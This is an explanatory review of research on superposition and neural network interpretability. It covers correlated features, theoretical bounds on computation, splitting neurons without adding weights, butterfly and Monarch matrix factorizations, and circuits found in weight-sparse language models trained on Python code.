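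Small blocks are easier to interpret because their axes can be chosen so that each neuron responds to only a few features, whereas in a large block some neurons respond to many features whichever axes are chosen. Neither model restricts the form of W, so the difference between them comes from the task and output layer rather than from a weight parameterization. A block-diagonal constraint on W would force small blocks, but it would also fix in advance which inputs could share one.

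### Correlated features

Overlap doesn't always cause errors when features are dependent, as they are in real text. The argument so far treats it as a source of error, which is reasonable for independent features. Suppose two features always have the same strength t, and the network has one dimension for both. If w₁ = w₂ = 0.71, every entry of WᵀW is 0.5, and each output is 0.5t + 0.5t = t, so half of each feature's reconstruction comes from the other feature. The network makes no errors, even without the ReLU, although each feature has a capacity of only 1/2.

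Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference. They trained the same kind of autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. Words for the months formed a circle in calendar order, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the passages that mentioned "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with its surrounding words than without them.

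A tight bottleneck and weight decay both encouraged this arrangement. Words formed clear clusters by meaning in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but weight decay brought the clusters back at 800. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the sizes of the weights. If the ReLU has to filter out interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network instead keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most, the squared weights add up to m. For all 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals are roughly 10,000 and 800, and weight decay favours the smaller one.

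Besides crowding unrelated features together, a low-rank constraint may therefore push co-occurring features toward similar directions, which makes the geometry more meaningful but the individual features harder to separate. When only one of the two features in the example above is present, the network outputs both at half strength.

In earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room, and side by side only when there wasn't. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the earlier experiments used correlated pairs or small groups, whereas a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in word use. Both mechanisms operated in their networks. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear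 one. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates, and their model ties the encoder to the decoder, unlike most low-rank layers.

### Computing with a limited number of weights

Storing features is easier than computing with them. In theory, the number of sparse features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n. A network also has to compute new features from them, such as the AND of "blue" and "legal citation", which detects when both are present.

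*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features, provided that only a few are active at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features with weights of 1, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A neuron that reads features 3, 8 and 20 responds if any two of them are active, so its output alone doesn't identify which pair is active. Averaging all the neurons that read both 3 and 8 gives a good estimate of their AND, because the false positives come from different features in different neurons. The number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

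In this construction, the fraction of nonzero input weights shrinks toward zero as m grows, yet every neuron is polysemantic, so sparse weights alone don't rule out superposition. Superposition doesn't require sparse weights either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random dense weights also represents all the pairwise ANDs, so a linear readout could find those ANDs even in a network that never uses them.

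If the incoming features are in superposition, the layer must first separate them by multiplying its sparse weights by a readout matrix. The result is generally dense unless the feature directions are sparse. Hänni and colleagues also add layers that clean up accumulated errors, which lets a deep network of width d emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds on the number of parameters needed to compute in superposition. The simplest case is a network that must rearrange m features into a specified order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different parameter values, so some order needs at least log₂(m!) bits of parameters. For 1,000 features that is about 8,500 bits, and the bound grows like m log m. A similar count applies when the network must compute a chosen set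 of m′ ANDs, and the bounds keep the same form if the network makes mistakes on a small enough fraction of inputs.

This argument counts only the information in the parameters, so it applies to every weight structure. At 8 bits per weight, a dense 1,024 × 1,024 layer could specify any order of at most about 480,000 features, and a butterfly layer at most about 13,000. These are upper limits, and a structure may fall far below them. For example, a diagonal layer has enough bits for about 970 features, but it can't reorder any. For sparse weights, the total also includes the information in the positions of the nonzero entries.

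The corresponding limit on neurons does depend on the structure. A square dense matrix has n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, computing m′ features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit's own construction comes close, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons. It expands the compressed features, rearranges or combines them and compresses them again, with thresholds to remove the noise. Hänni and colleagues' single layer doesn't contradict the bound, because it computes every pair and so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The later weights that select particular pairs have to encode that choice.

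The bounds suggest that, for this task, superposition saves many neurons but few, if any, parameters. A network with a dedicated neuron for each of m′ ANDs needs two nonzero input weights per neuron. Recording the positions of those weights takes about 2m′ log₂ m bits, which is within a constant factor of the minimum. A network with a fixed number of nonzero weights but no limit on neurons would therefore gain little from sharing neurons. Fixed parameter expansion tests this idea directly by spreading the same number of weights over more neurons. Elhage and colleagues make a related argument that if only active neurons required computation, a network could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones with about the same amount of computation.

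The argument doesn't extend to the residual stream if its width stays fixed. When more features than dimensions pass through it, they must overlap, no matter how sparse the surrounding weights are. The bounds also assume idealised features that are either on or off, with only a few active at once. The number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features, and their strongest lower bounds require the outputs to appear in a specified order.

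Training may not find the most efficient solution either. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes small networks with fewer neurons than their 100 features. Networks trained to minimise the squared error learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. Networks trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons.

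## Small experiments where the right answer is known

If sharing neurons saves few parameters, spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons should reduce interference. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026) on logical formulas, where they knew every feature in advance. Butterfly matrices allow a similar check, because mathematicians know how to write the Fourier transform and related transforms as products of sparse factors.

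### Splitting neurons without adding weights

The formulas have the form (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈) OR …, and no input appears twice. Each group of four inputs is a clause and counts as one feature. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons has to output whether any clause is true.

A single neuron can detect a clause. If true inputs equal 1 and false inputs equal 0, a neuron with weights of 1 on x₁ to x₄ and a bias of −3 outputs 1 when all four are true and 0 otherwise. Adding weights of 1 on x₅ to x₈ lets the same neuron detect a second clause, but it then also responds when only x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ are true, which satisfies neither clause.

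Fixed parameter expansion splits such neurons in four steps:

1. Train the dense network until it has nearly converged, which takes 25 passes through the data in most of the experiments.
2. Replace each neuron with α sub-neurons and divide the original neuron's inputs among them, so that no two share an input. Each sub-neuron keeps the original weights on its own inputs, along with the original bias and output weights.
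3. Delete the smallest weights in either layer until the total is back to its old value, since copying the output weights has added a few.
4. Hold the zeros in place and train again. The dense network gets the same amount of extra training, for a fair comparison.

With eight neurons, 32 inputs and one output, the dense network has 8 × 32 + 8 = 264 weights. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 sub-neurons with 16 inputs each, or 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 weights, so step 3 deletes eight of them. These counts leave out the biases, which double.

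How the inputs are divided matters. In the two-clause example, if one sub-neuron gets x₁ to x₄ and the other gets x₅ to x₈, the false alarm disappears because each sub-neuron receives only two true inputs. A random split might instead give x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ to one sub-neuron. That sub-neuron keeps the false alarm, and neither sub-neuron can still detect a true clause, because each receives only half of the clause's inputs. Retraining then has to correct these errors or compensate for them with other neurons.

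### Fewer collisions, but also fewer detectors

Kong and colleagues estimate how much random splitting reduces interference. A neuron covers a clause if it reads all of the clause's inputs, and a collision is one neuron covering a pair of clauses. Suppose each clause has k inputs and each sub-neuron reads a random fraction 1/α of all the inputs. A sub-neuron then covers a given clause with probability of about α^−k, and covers both clauses of a given pair with probability of about α^−2k. There are α times as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

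α · α^−2k = α^−(2k−1).

For α = 2 and k = 4, the factor is 1/128. The same zeros make it less likely that any neuron covers a given clause. To cover all C clauses with probability 1 − ε, the original network needs more than about α^(k−1) · ln(C/ε) neurons. For eight clauses and a probability of 95%, that is about 41 neurons.

Their illustrative network has eight clauses but only eight neurons, so it falls well short of that. The accuracies below are from Kong and colleagues. The other columns follow from their definitions, ignoring the eight deleted weights.

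| Network | Collisions | Neurons covering each clause | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 neurons | 224 | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split, 16 sub-neurons | about 0.5 | 0.8 on average | 88.7% |
| Split by clause, 16 sub-neurons | 96 | 8 | 99.4% |

The random split has even fewer collisions than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes many more than 32 inputs. The random split also has a more than 40% chance of leaving any given clause without a neuron that covers it. Splitting by clause, so that each sub-neuron reads four whole clauses, leaves almost half of the collisions in place but gives the best accuracy.

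Because random splits work, Kong and colleagues conclude that having fewer collisions matters more than assigning inputs precisely. But in this example, random splitting adds 10 percentage points and assigning whole clauses adds nearly 11 more, and the number of collisions doesn't predict which network does better.

The dense network's eight neurons were also enough to solve the task perfectly, with one for each of the eight clauses. This works even with the experiment's noisy inputs, where true values range from 3 to 3.5 and false ones from 0 to 0.5. Four true inputs add up to at least 12, and three true inputs and a false one add up to at most 11, so a bias of −11.5 separates them. Training didn't find this solution in the dense network, so the experiment shows that well-placed zeros help training separate features.

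### Overlap before and after splitting

Kong and colleagues also measured feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. In networks with eight original neurons and eight clauses, total capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 after splitting by clause and to 6.8 after random splitting. Capacity per clause therefore rose from about 0.5 to almost 0.9 of a dimension. The average cosine similarity between different neurons' weight vectors, which is zero for vectors at right angles, fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after random splitting.

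Some of the fall in cosine similarity is automatic. If two neurons each keep a random half of their inputs, they share only about a quarter of the inputs, and the cosine between their weight vectors roughly halves before any retraining. The capacity figures are more informative, but they differ little between the two ways of splitting, even though splitting by clause consistently gave higher accuracy on these formulas. Low overlap means that the clauses have distinct weight patterns, but there may still be no neuron that detects a whole clause.

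Splitting helped most where features were crowded. The gains shrank as the original network got wider. With eight neurons, the gains grew with the number of clauses and levelled off beyond about 16. Across widths, networks whose capacity and cosine similarity improved more also gained more accuracy.

### Image classifiers and the control with shared inputs

Nobody knows the true features of a photograph, so for images Kong and colleagues guessed which inputs belong together by clustering the first layer's weights. They mostly used CLIP, an existing image model, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. Splitting raised accuracy on all four image datasets, but the guessed groups generally did no better than random ones, probably because they didn't match the real features.

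A control experiment tested whether the sub-neurons need separate inputs. It used the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights, but with each sub-neuron's inputs chosen independently. The two halves of a neuron could then share some inputs, and about a quarter of the original inputs reached neither half. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split, inputs may be shared | Split, separate inputs |
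|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit comes from separate inputs and not from width alone. That fits the results for the wider networks, where the control does slightly worse than the dense network. In the narrowest networks, however, the control achieves all or nearly all of the gain. The collision estimate doesn't explain the advantage of separate inputs, because its derivation allows sub-neurons to share inputs.

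Here too, random splitting helped more when crowding was greater. With ten neurons, it added 0.8 percentage points when the task had 40 categories and 5.9 when it had 100. In a five-layer network on the 1,000-category ImageNet dataset, it added at most 1.3 points.

Some of the largest gains came from cases where dense training had failed. When Kong and colleagues trained the image-processing layers together with an eight-neuron classifier, one dense version stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance level for 100 categories. Splitting raised accuracy to 42% with guessed groups and 15% with random ones. Because the dense network had learned nothing, it is a poor baseline for measuring interference between features.

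The method also works when two of every four weights are zero, a pattern that recent GPUs support. With eight neurons, this version reached 61.7%, compared with 61.9% for unrestricted random zeros and 53.9% for the dense network.

### From lower overlap to readable circuits

In a preliminary analysis of circuits in the logical networks, Kong and colleagues identified the true clause for each test example and traced the hidden-layer weights that contributed to its activations. Networks split by clause generally had fewer weights that served two or more clauses. Clustering the weights also recovered the correct groups of inputs more reliably in these networks than in dense ones. But the experimenters had used those groups to place the zeros, so some of this agreement is built in.

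This is not yet a circuit that a person can read. In the eight-clause network, a sub-neuron may take input from four clauses, and someone still has to work out which of them it detects. The analysis also includes no ablations to test whether a proposed circuit is faithful. For the image classifiers, nobody has established what the sub-neurons detect.

Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers either, and their networks have no attention heads or residual stream. They present the method as a way to study interference and leave larger models to future work.

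### Sparse factors can have a dense product

A sub-neuron with 16 inputs depends directly on only those 16. In a butterfly matrix, the zeros are in the factors and can disappear when the factors are multiplied.

The 8 × 8 Hadamard matrix H₈ has 64 entries, each 1 or −1. Dao and colleagues, in their paper on learning fast algorithms, factor it recursively:

H₈ = [I₄ I₄; I₄ −I₄] · [H₄ 0; 0 H₄],

where I₄ is the 4 × 4 identity matrix. Applying the same rule to H₄ gives three factors in total. Each one takes pairs of numbers (a, b) and replaces them with (a + b, a − b). The first factor to act pairs neighbouring positions, the next pairs positions two apart, and the last pairs positions four apart. Each factor has two nonzero entries in each of its eight rows, so the three have 48 nonzeros, against 64 in the full matrix.

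Suppose only the sixth input is active.

| Stage | Vector | Nonzero positions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| After pairing neighbours | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| After pairing positions two apart | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 |
| After pairing positions four apart | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 8 |

Every input reaches all eight outputs. If each input coordinate starts with one feature, each coordinate responds to two features after the first factor, four after the second and eight after the third. The features stay at right angles to each other, so their overlap is zero, but none of them lines up with an axis any more.

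Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, describe multiplying sparse matrices as sending information through a grid. For the product to be dense, there must be a path from every input to every output. They chose butterfly factors because these provide all the paths with few weights. A block-diagonal matrix doesn't provide them, since an input in one block never reaches an output in another. Spreading information this way is efficient, but it makes it harder to trace an output back to a few inputs.

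### Recovering known transforms

Dao and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such factors. They took the complete matrix of a known transform and adjusted the butterfly entries to minimise the squared difference between the factors' product and that matrix. At width N, N independent input-output examples would determine the same matrix.

Many fast algorithms also begin by reordering the inputs, for example by separating odd and even positions. Each level could use one of eight reorderings, which makes about a billion combinations at width 1,024. During training, each level used a weighted blend of the eight so that the choice could be learned. After training, at least 99% of the weight was typically on one option.

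They counted a transform as recovered when the root-mean-square error per entry fell below 0.0001, and stopped training at that point. Smaller differences between the recovered transforms therefore mean little.

| Matrix | Error at width 512 | Error at width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.00008 | 0.00006 |
| Cosine (used in JPEG images) | 0.00003 | 0.00007 |
| Hadamard | 0.00006 | 0.00004 |
| Convolution | 0.00006 | 0.019 |
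| Legendre | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Random | 0.044 | 0.031 |

A typical entry of the Fourier matrix at width 1,024 has size 1/32, or about 0.031, so the error is about 0.2% of an entry. Convolution needs two butterfly matrices in a row, and training found them at width 512 but not at 1,024. The Legendre transform follows a more general recursion that this parameterization doesn't capture. For the random matrix, the error is as large as the spread of the entries, so the trained butterfly matrix captures almost none of it.

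Stanford DAWN reports that sparse and low-rank approximations can't recover these transforms. For the Hadamard matrix at width 1,024, a butterfly has 20,480 weights. A sparse approximation of that size loses most of the matrix because it keeps only 2% of the entries, and all the matrix's entries are equally large. A low-rank approximation of that size also loses most of it, because it has rank 10 and the matrix acts equally strongly in all 1,024 directions.

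Training can recover a function without identifying a single algorithm for it. For the Fourier transform, training found the textbook algorithm's reordering, but Dao and colleagues also found many unconventional reorderings that give exact factorizations. Someone examining the factors from two training runs could see different intermediate steps, even though both sets of factors compute the Fourier transform.

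In another experiment, researchers at Stanford DAWN shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and placed a butterfly layer before a standard image classifier, so that the layer could learn to undo the shuffle. They gave each 2 × 2 block in the layer the form [a 1−a; 1−a a], which makes a easy to read, because 1 means keep the two pixels in place and 0 means swap them. Accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 73.7% without the extra layer, 84.4% with a dense layer in its place and 94.9% on unshuffled images.

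High accuracy suggests that the layer undid much of the shuffle, but it doesn't show that it found the exact permutation. The readable form also came from the extra restriction on the blocks, and a penalty on images with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels helped the training. Stanford DAWN notes that the matrices learned by butterfly layers in ordinary image classifiers "do not necessarily have any special structure".

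### When the factors are unique

Different reorderings can give different factors. In *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) prove that when the order is fixed, the factors are unique apart from the scale of each intermediate coordinate. The theorem requires every intermediate coordinate to have at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. If all of a coordinate's incoming weights are zero, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the product.

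The proof recovers the factors one at a time. In the 8 × 8 case, it separates the last factor to act from the product of the other two. Each intermediate coordinate depends on four inputs and affects two outputs, so it contributes a 2 × 4 block of the full matrix. The eight blocks cover all 64 entries without overlapping, so each block comes from a single coordinate and must be a column of two numbers times a row of four, with only the scale undetermined.

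In the Hadamard matrix, for example, the entries in rows 1 and 5 and columns 5 to 8 are

[1 1 1 1; −1 −1 −1 −1],

which is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, 1, 1, 1). The column gives two entries of the last factor, and the row gives four entries of the product of the other two. Repeating the procedure on that product recovers the remaining factors.

A butterfly layer of width 1,024 has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 intermediate coordinates that can each be rescaled without changing the layer's output, but none of these rescalings mixes coordinates. The intermediate coordinates therefore have a definite meaning even with no nonlinear function between the factors, unlike the coordinates inside a low-rank bottleneck.

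That meaning may still not correspond to a feature. For example, the fifth coordinate after the first Hadamard factor is x₅ + x₆, even if the two inputs represent unrelated features.

The theorem assumes that the matrix is exactly a butterfly product, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how much the recovered factors change when the matrix contains noise. They suggest that the result could help copy a dense network into a butterfly network if the dense one has hidden butterfly factors, but they don't test whether trained networks have such factors.

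Some ambiguity returns when a matrix has been shuffled in an unknown way. *Butterfly factorization by algorithmic identification of rank-one blocks* (2023) searches for the row and column groups in this case and notes that several permutations can produce the same groups.

### Tracing circuits through butterfly and Monarch layers

Monarch matrices are related to butterfly matrices but faster, and use two block-diagonal factors with a fixed permutation between them. *SaMA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, defines them for width N = n², with n dense n × n blocks in each factor and a permutation that transposes the coordinates as if they formed an n × n grid. At width 1,024, the first factor mixes each input with the 31 others in its block. The permutation then sends the block's 32 results to 32 different blocks in the second factor, each of which writes to 32 outputs, so the input reaches all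 1,024.

Dao and colleagues prove in the Monarch paper that every butterfly matrix is also a Monarch matrix. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) describes the two as ends of one family, which ranges from two factors (Monarch) to log₂ N factors (butterfly). The "circuits" in that title are a type of probability model, not the circuits of interpretability research.

Searches of the research literature found no study of features or circuits in a butterfly or Monarch network, so the rest of this section is inference from the structure of the matrices, without evidence from trained models.

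The uniqueness argument should also apply to the standard Monarch matrix. Each intermediate coordinate accounts for its own non-overlapping 32 × 32 block of entries, so it is determined up to scale. Some versions, such as the one in *Memory-Efficient Acceleration of Block Low-Rank Foundation Models on Resource Constrained GPUs*, allow each block a higher rank. Several coordinates then contribute to the same block and can mix, as in a small low-rank layer.

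Tracing circuits looks harder. The table counts the weights that someone would have to examine in one layer of width 1,024.

| Structure | Total weights | Weights on the path from one input to one output | Input-output connections that use each weight | Weights behind one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Sparse (1 in 1,000) | about 1,050 | 0 or 1 | 1 | about 1 |
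| Monarch | 65,536 | 2 | 32 | 1,056 |
| Butterfly | 20,480 | 10 | 512 | 2,046 |

A butterfly layer has far fewer weights than a dense one, but explaining a single output involves about twice as many weights. Ablation is also less precise, because zeroing one butterfly weight changes 512 connections between inputs and outputs, while zeroing one weight in a dense or sparse matrix removes only one. A circuit could still be small if training drove many of the butterfly's weights to zero, but the structure doesn't make that more likely.

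The order of the coordinates would matter too. Liu and colleagues object to block-diagonal matrices because they group a neuron's dimensions by index number, which usually has no meaning. Butterfly factors also pair coordinates by index, although successive factors eventually combine every pair of inputs.

Kong and colleagues' logical formulas would be convenient for testing this. Each clause occupies four neighbouring inputs, so the first two butterfly factors could sum each clause's inputs and the later ones could pass the sum on unchanged. Shuffling the inputs would make the same two factors combine parts of different clauses. In a deeper network, earlier layers might learn to put related features next to each other, which would make the intermediate sums easier to interpret.

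## Language models trained with nearly all weights at zero

Butterfly factors have their zeros in fixed places, whatever features the network learns. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead let training determine which weights to keep, and did this for whole language models. Their models predict Python code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either.

### Training on a budget of nonzero weights

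The models closely follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, or channels. The training text is synthetic Python, with 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more ordinary code.

Training uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay. After every step, the program keeps the k largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, [0.9 −0.1; 0.05 −0.7] becomes [0.9 0; 0 −0.7]. The next step still updates all four entries, so a zeroed weight returns if its new value is among the two largest by absolute value.

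At first k equals the number of weights in the matrix. It then falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models), until as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights, so it grows tenfold when L0 falls a hundredfold. Without this factor, lowering k gradually gave no benefit. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The only dense component is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token alone. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

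The limit on nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights around it nonzero. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single residual channel represents.

The models also have sparse activations. At several points in each layer, a function keeps the largest quarter of the values by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues varied this fraction while holding the model's size and L0 fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between prediction quality and circuit size, but too much made it worse. They also found that the kurtosis of the activations rises as the weights become sparser, so sparse weights produce some activation sparsity on their own. These experiments show that both constraints help, but not how much each contributes to the final result.

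In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested activation sparsity without sparse weights. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to judge whether other texts would activate it. These judgments were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for a dense model of the same width and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

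Activation sparsity is therefore enough to make many neurons readable, but it doesn't remove connections. Each of those neurons still has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, whereas a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models has a few dozen connections.

### How to measure a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it continues a line with `.add` if a variable holds a set and with `+=` if the variable holds a string.

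They then look for the smallest part of the network that can do each task. The search works with nodes, each of which is a single number at one point in the computation. It can be a neuron's output, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or the value that a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. The search has four steps:

1. Give every node a trainable switch. If the switch is off, the node's average activation over the pretraining text replaces its actual activation. The setting is the same for every prompt and every position in the text.
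2. Freeze the model's weights and train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, after rescaling and shifting the model's final scores.
4. Count the edges (nonzero weights) between the remaining nodes.

A loss of 0.15 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 86%, because e^−0.15 is about 0.86. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its edge counts across the tasks, which keeps a single large circuit from dominating the score. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505.

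The search can miss smaller circuits, so each count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues tuned the search separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The search found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss, but the researchers still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand to get clean diagrams.

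### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

When Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most of those weights barely matter, while a sparse model may have only a few. The comparison is still informative because the sparse circuit has to reach the same task loss with its few edges, and because a person reading the dense circuit would have to check each of the 100 weights before dismissing it.

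The number of nonzero weights and the model's size control the trade-off between capability and circuit size. At a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while holding that number fixed improves the trade-off, so a larger and sparser model can have both better predictions and smaller circuits. This agrees with the parameter-counting argument that a network with a fixed number of nonzero weights and plenty of neurons gains little from making features share neurons. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

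Pruning shows that each circuit is sufficient for its task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary, and task performance collapsed when they replaced only the circuit's activations with their averages. But passing both tests doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits can misrepresent what the full model computes.

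### Closing a string, unit by unit

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in detail closes strings. After `print("hello`, the model should predict a double quote, and after `print('hello`, a single quote. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit's four stages, which the table breaks down by node. A residual channel counts as two nodes if one layer writes to it and a later layer reads from it.

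| Stage | Nodes | Incoming edges | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening quote | 2 residual channels, read | none | one carries single quotes, the other double quotes |
| First feedforward layer | 2 neurons | 4 | one detects any quote, the other distinguishes the two kinds |
| Storage | 2 residual channels, written | 2 | hold the neurons' results |
| Attention layer 10, input | the same 2 channels, read | none | supply the key and the value |
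| Attention layer 10, head | 1 query, 1 key, 1 value | 2 | find the opening quote and copy its kind |
| Output | 1 residual channel, written | 1 | favours one closing quote over the other |

In `print("hello`, the opening quote activates a channel for double quotes, which two neurons read. The first neuron responds the same way to single and double quotes, and its output becomes the key for an attention head. The second neuron's output indicates the kind of quote and becomes the value. At the end of the string, the key is high only at the opening quote, so the head attends there and copies the kind of quote into the output channel. This raises the score of the matching closing token.

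The query appears to be constant, so the head always attends to quotes. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore reproduces about four-fifths of the query's effect, a good but inexact approximation.

They also examined the output channel outside the task, on ordinary code. Its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this channel because it is unusually clean, and many others aren't monosemantic.

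### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

A larger circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. The correct answer depends on whether the list is inside another list, so the model has to track the nesting depth.

The model measures how deeply brackets are nested using an attention head in an early layer, which spreads its attention over the preceding tokens and averages a signal that marks open brackets. The head writes the result to residual channel 1249, where a larger value indicates deeper nesting. A head in a later layer uses this value as its query. A learned threshold, called an attention sink, lets this second head attend to almost nothing when the query is small. If the query is large enough, the head writes to channel 1079, and the model predicts `]]`.

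Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each unclosed bracket contributes 1 and the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.07. In 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested one gives 2/20 = 0.10, so the model can distinguish them. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives 2/40 = 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model mistake that list for a nested one.

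Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the unpruned model, and both worked. Very long nested lists made the model predict `]` instead of `]]`, and the size of this effect varied with the value of channel 1249. A comment containing extra open brackets made it predict `]]` for a flat list. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

Such predictions are stronger evidence than a small circuit that merely performs the task, because they concern how the whole network handles new inputs. The dense models' mistakes suggest, less conclusively, that they average brackets too, since a different counting method might also fail on long lists.

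The simple account omits layer 3 because it largely repeats what layer 2 does to channel 1249. Gao and colleagues strengthened layer 2's contribution in the description to compensate. To test whether layer 3 was redundant, they replaced its output on this channel with a linear function of layer 2's output. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. They warn that rescaling one layer's contribution to make up for another's can hide superposition if researchers don't check for redundancy.

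### Used edges and attached edges

The string circuit uses 9 edges, but its nodes have 41 edges attached to them. The other 32 connect those nodes to the rest of the network. The model performs well enough on the string task when averages replace the values those 32 edges carry, but the edges may matter on other text. Someone who wants to know everything these nodes do therefore has to examine all 41 edges.

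The gap between the diagram and the network grows with the difficulty of the task.

| Circuit | Units in the description | Edges attached to them |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 12 nodes, joined by 9 edges | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

Gao and colleagues also left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the diagram for brackets, which have another 1,217 edges. The circuit for variable types resembles an induction head. After `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the token `set()`. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find `set()` and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues consider this explanation partial and say it may be hard to understand without examples from the task.

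In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined what single weights do across the whole training distribution instead of on one task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They used a language model to generate short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. If the rule is right, the first step should undo most of the change in predictions and the second should undo very little. A weight passed only if its rule held reliably on ten further samples of text.

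About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the feedforward layers of Gao and colleagues' model passed the test. The best-controlled comparison uses two models with the same architecture that Drori trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. The rules used in the test describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have failed because of these limitations.

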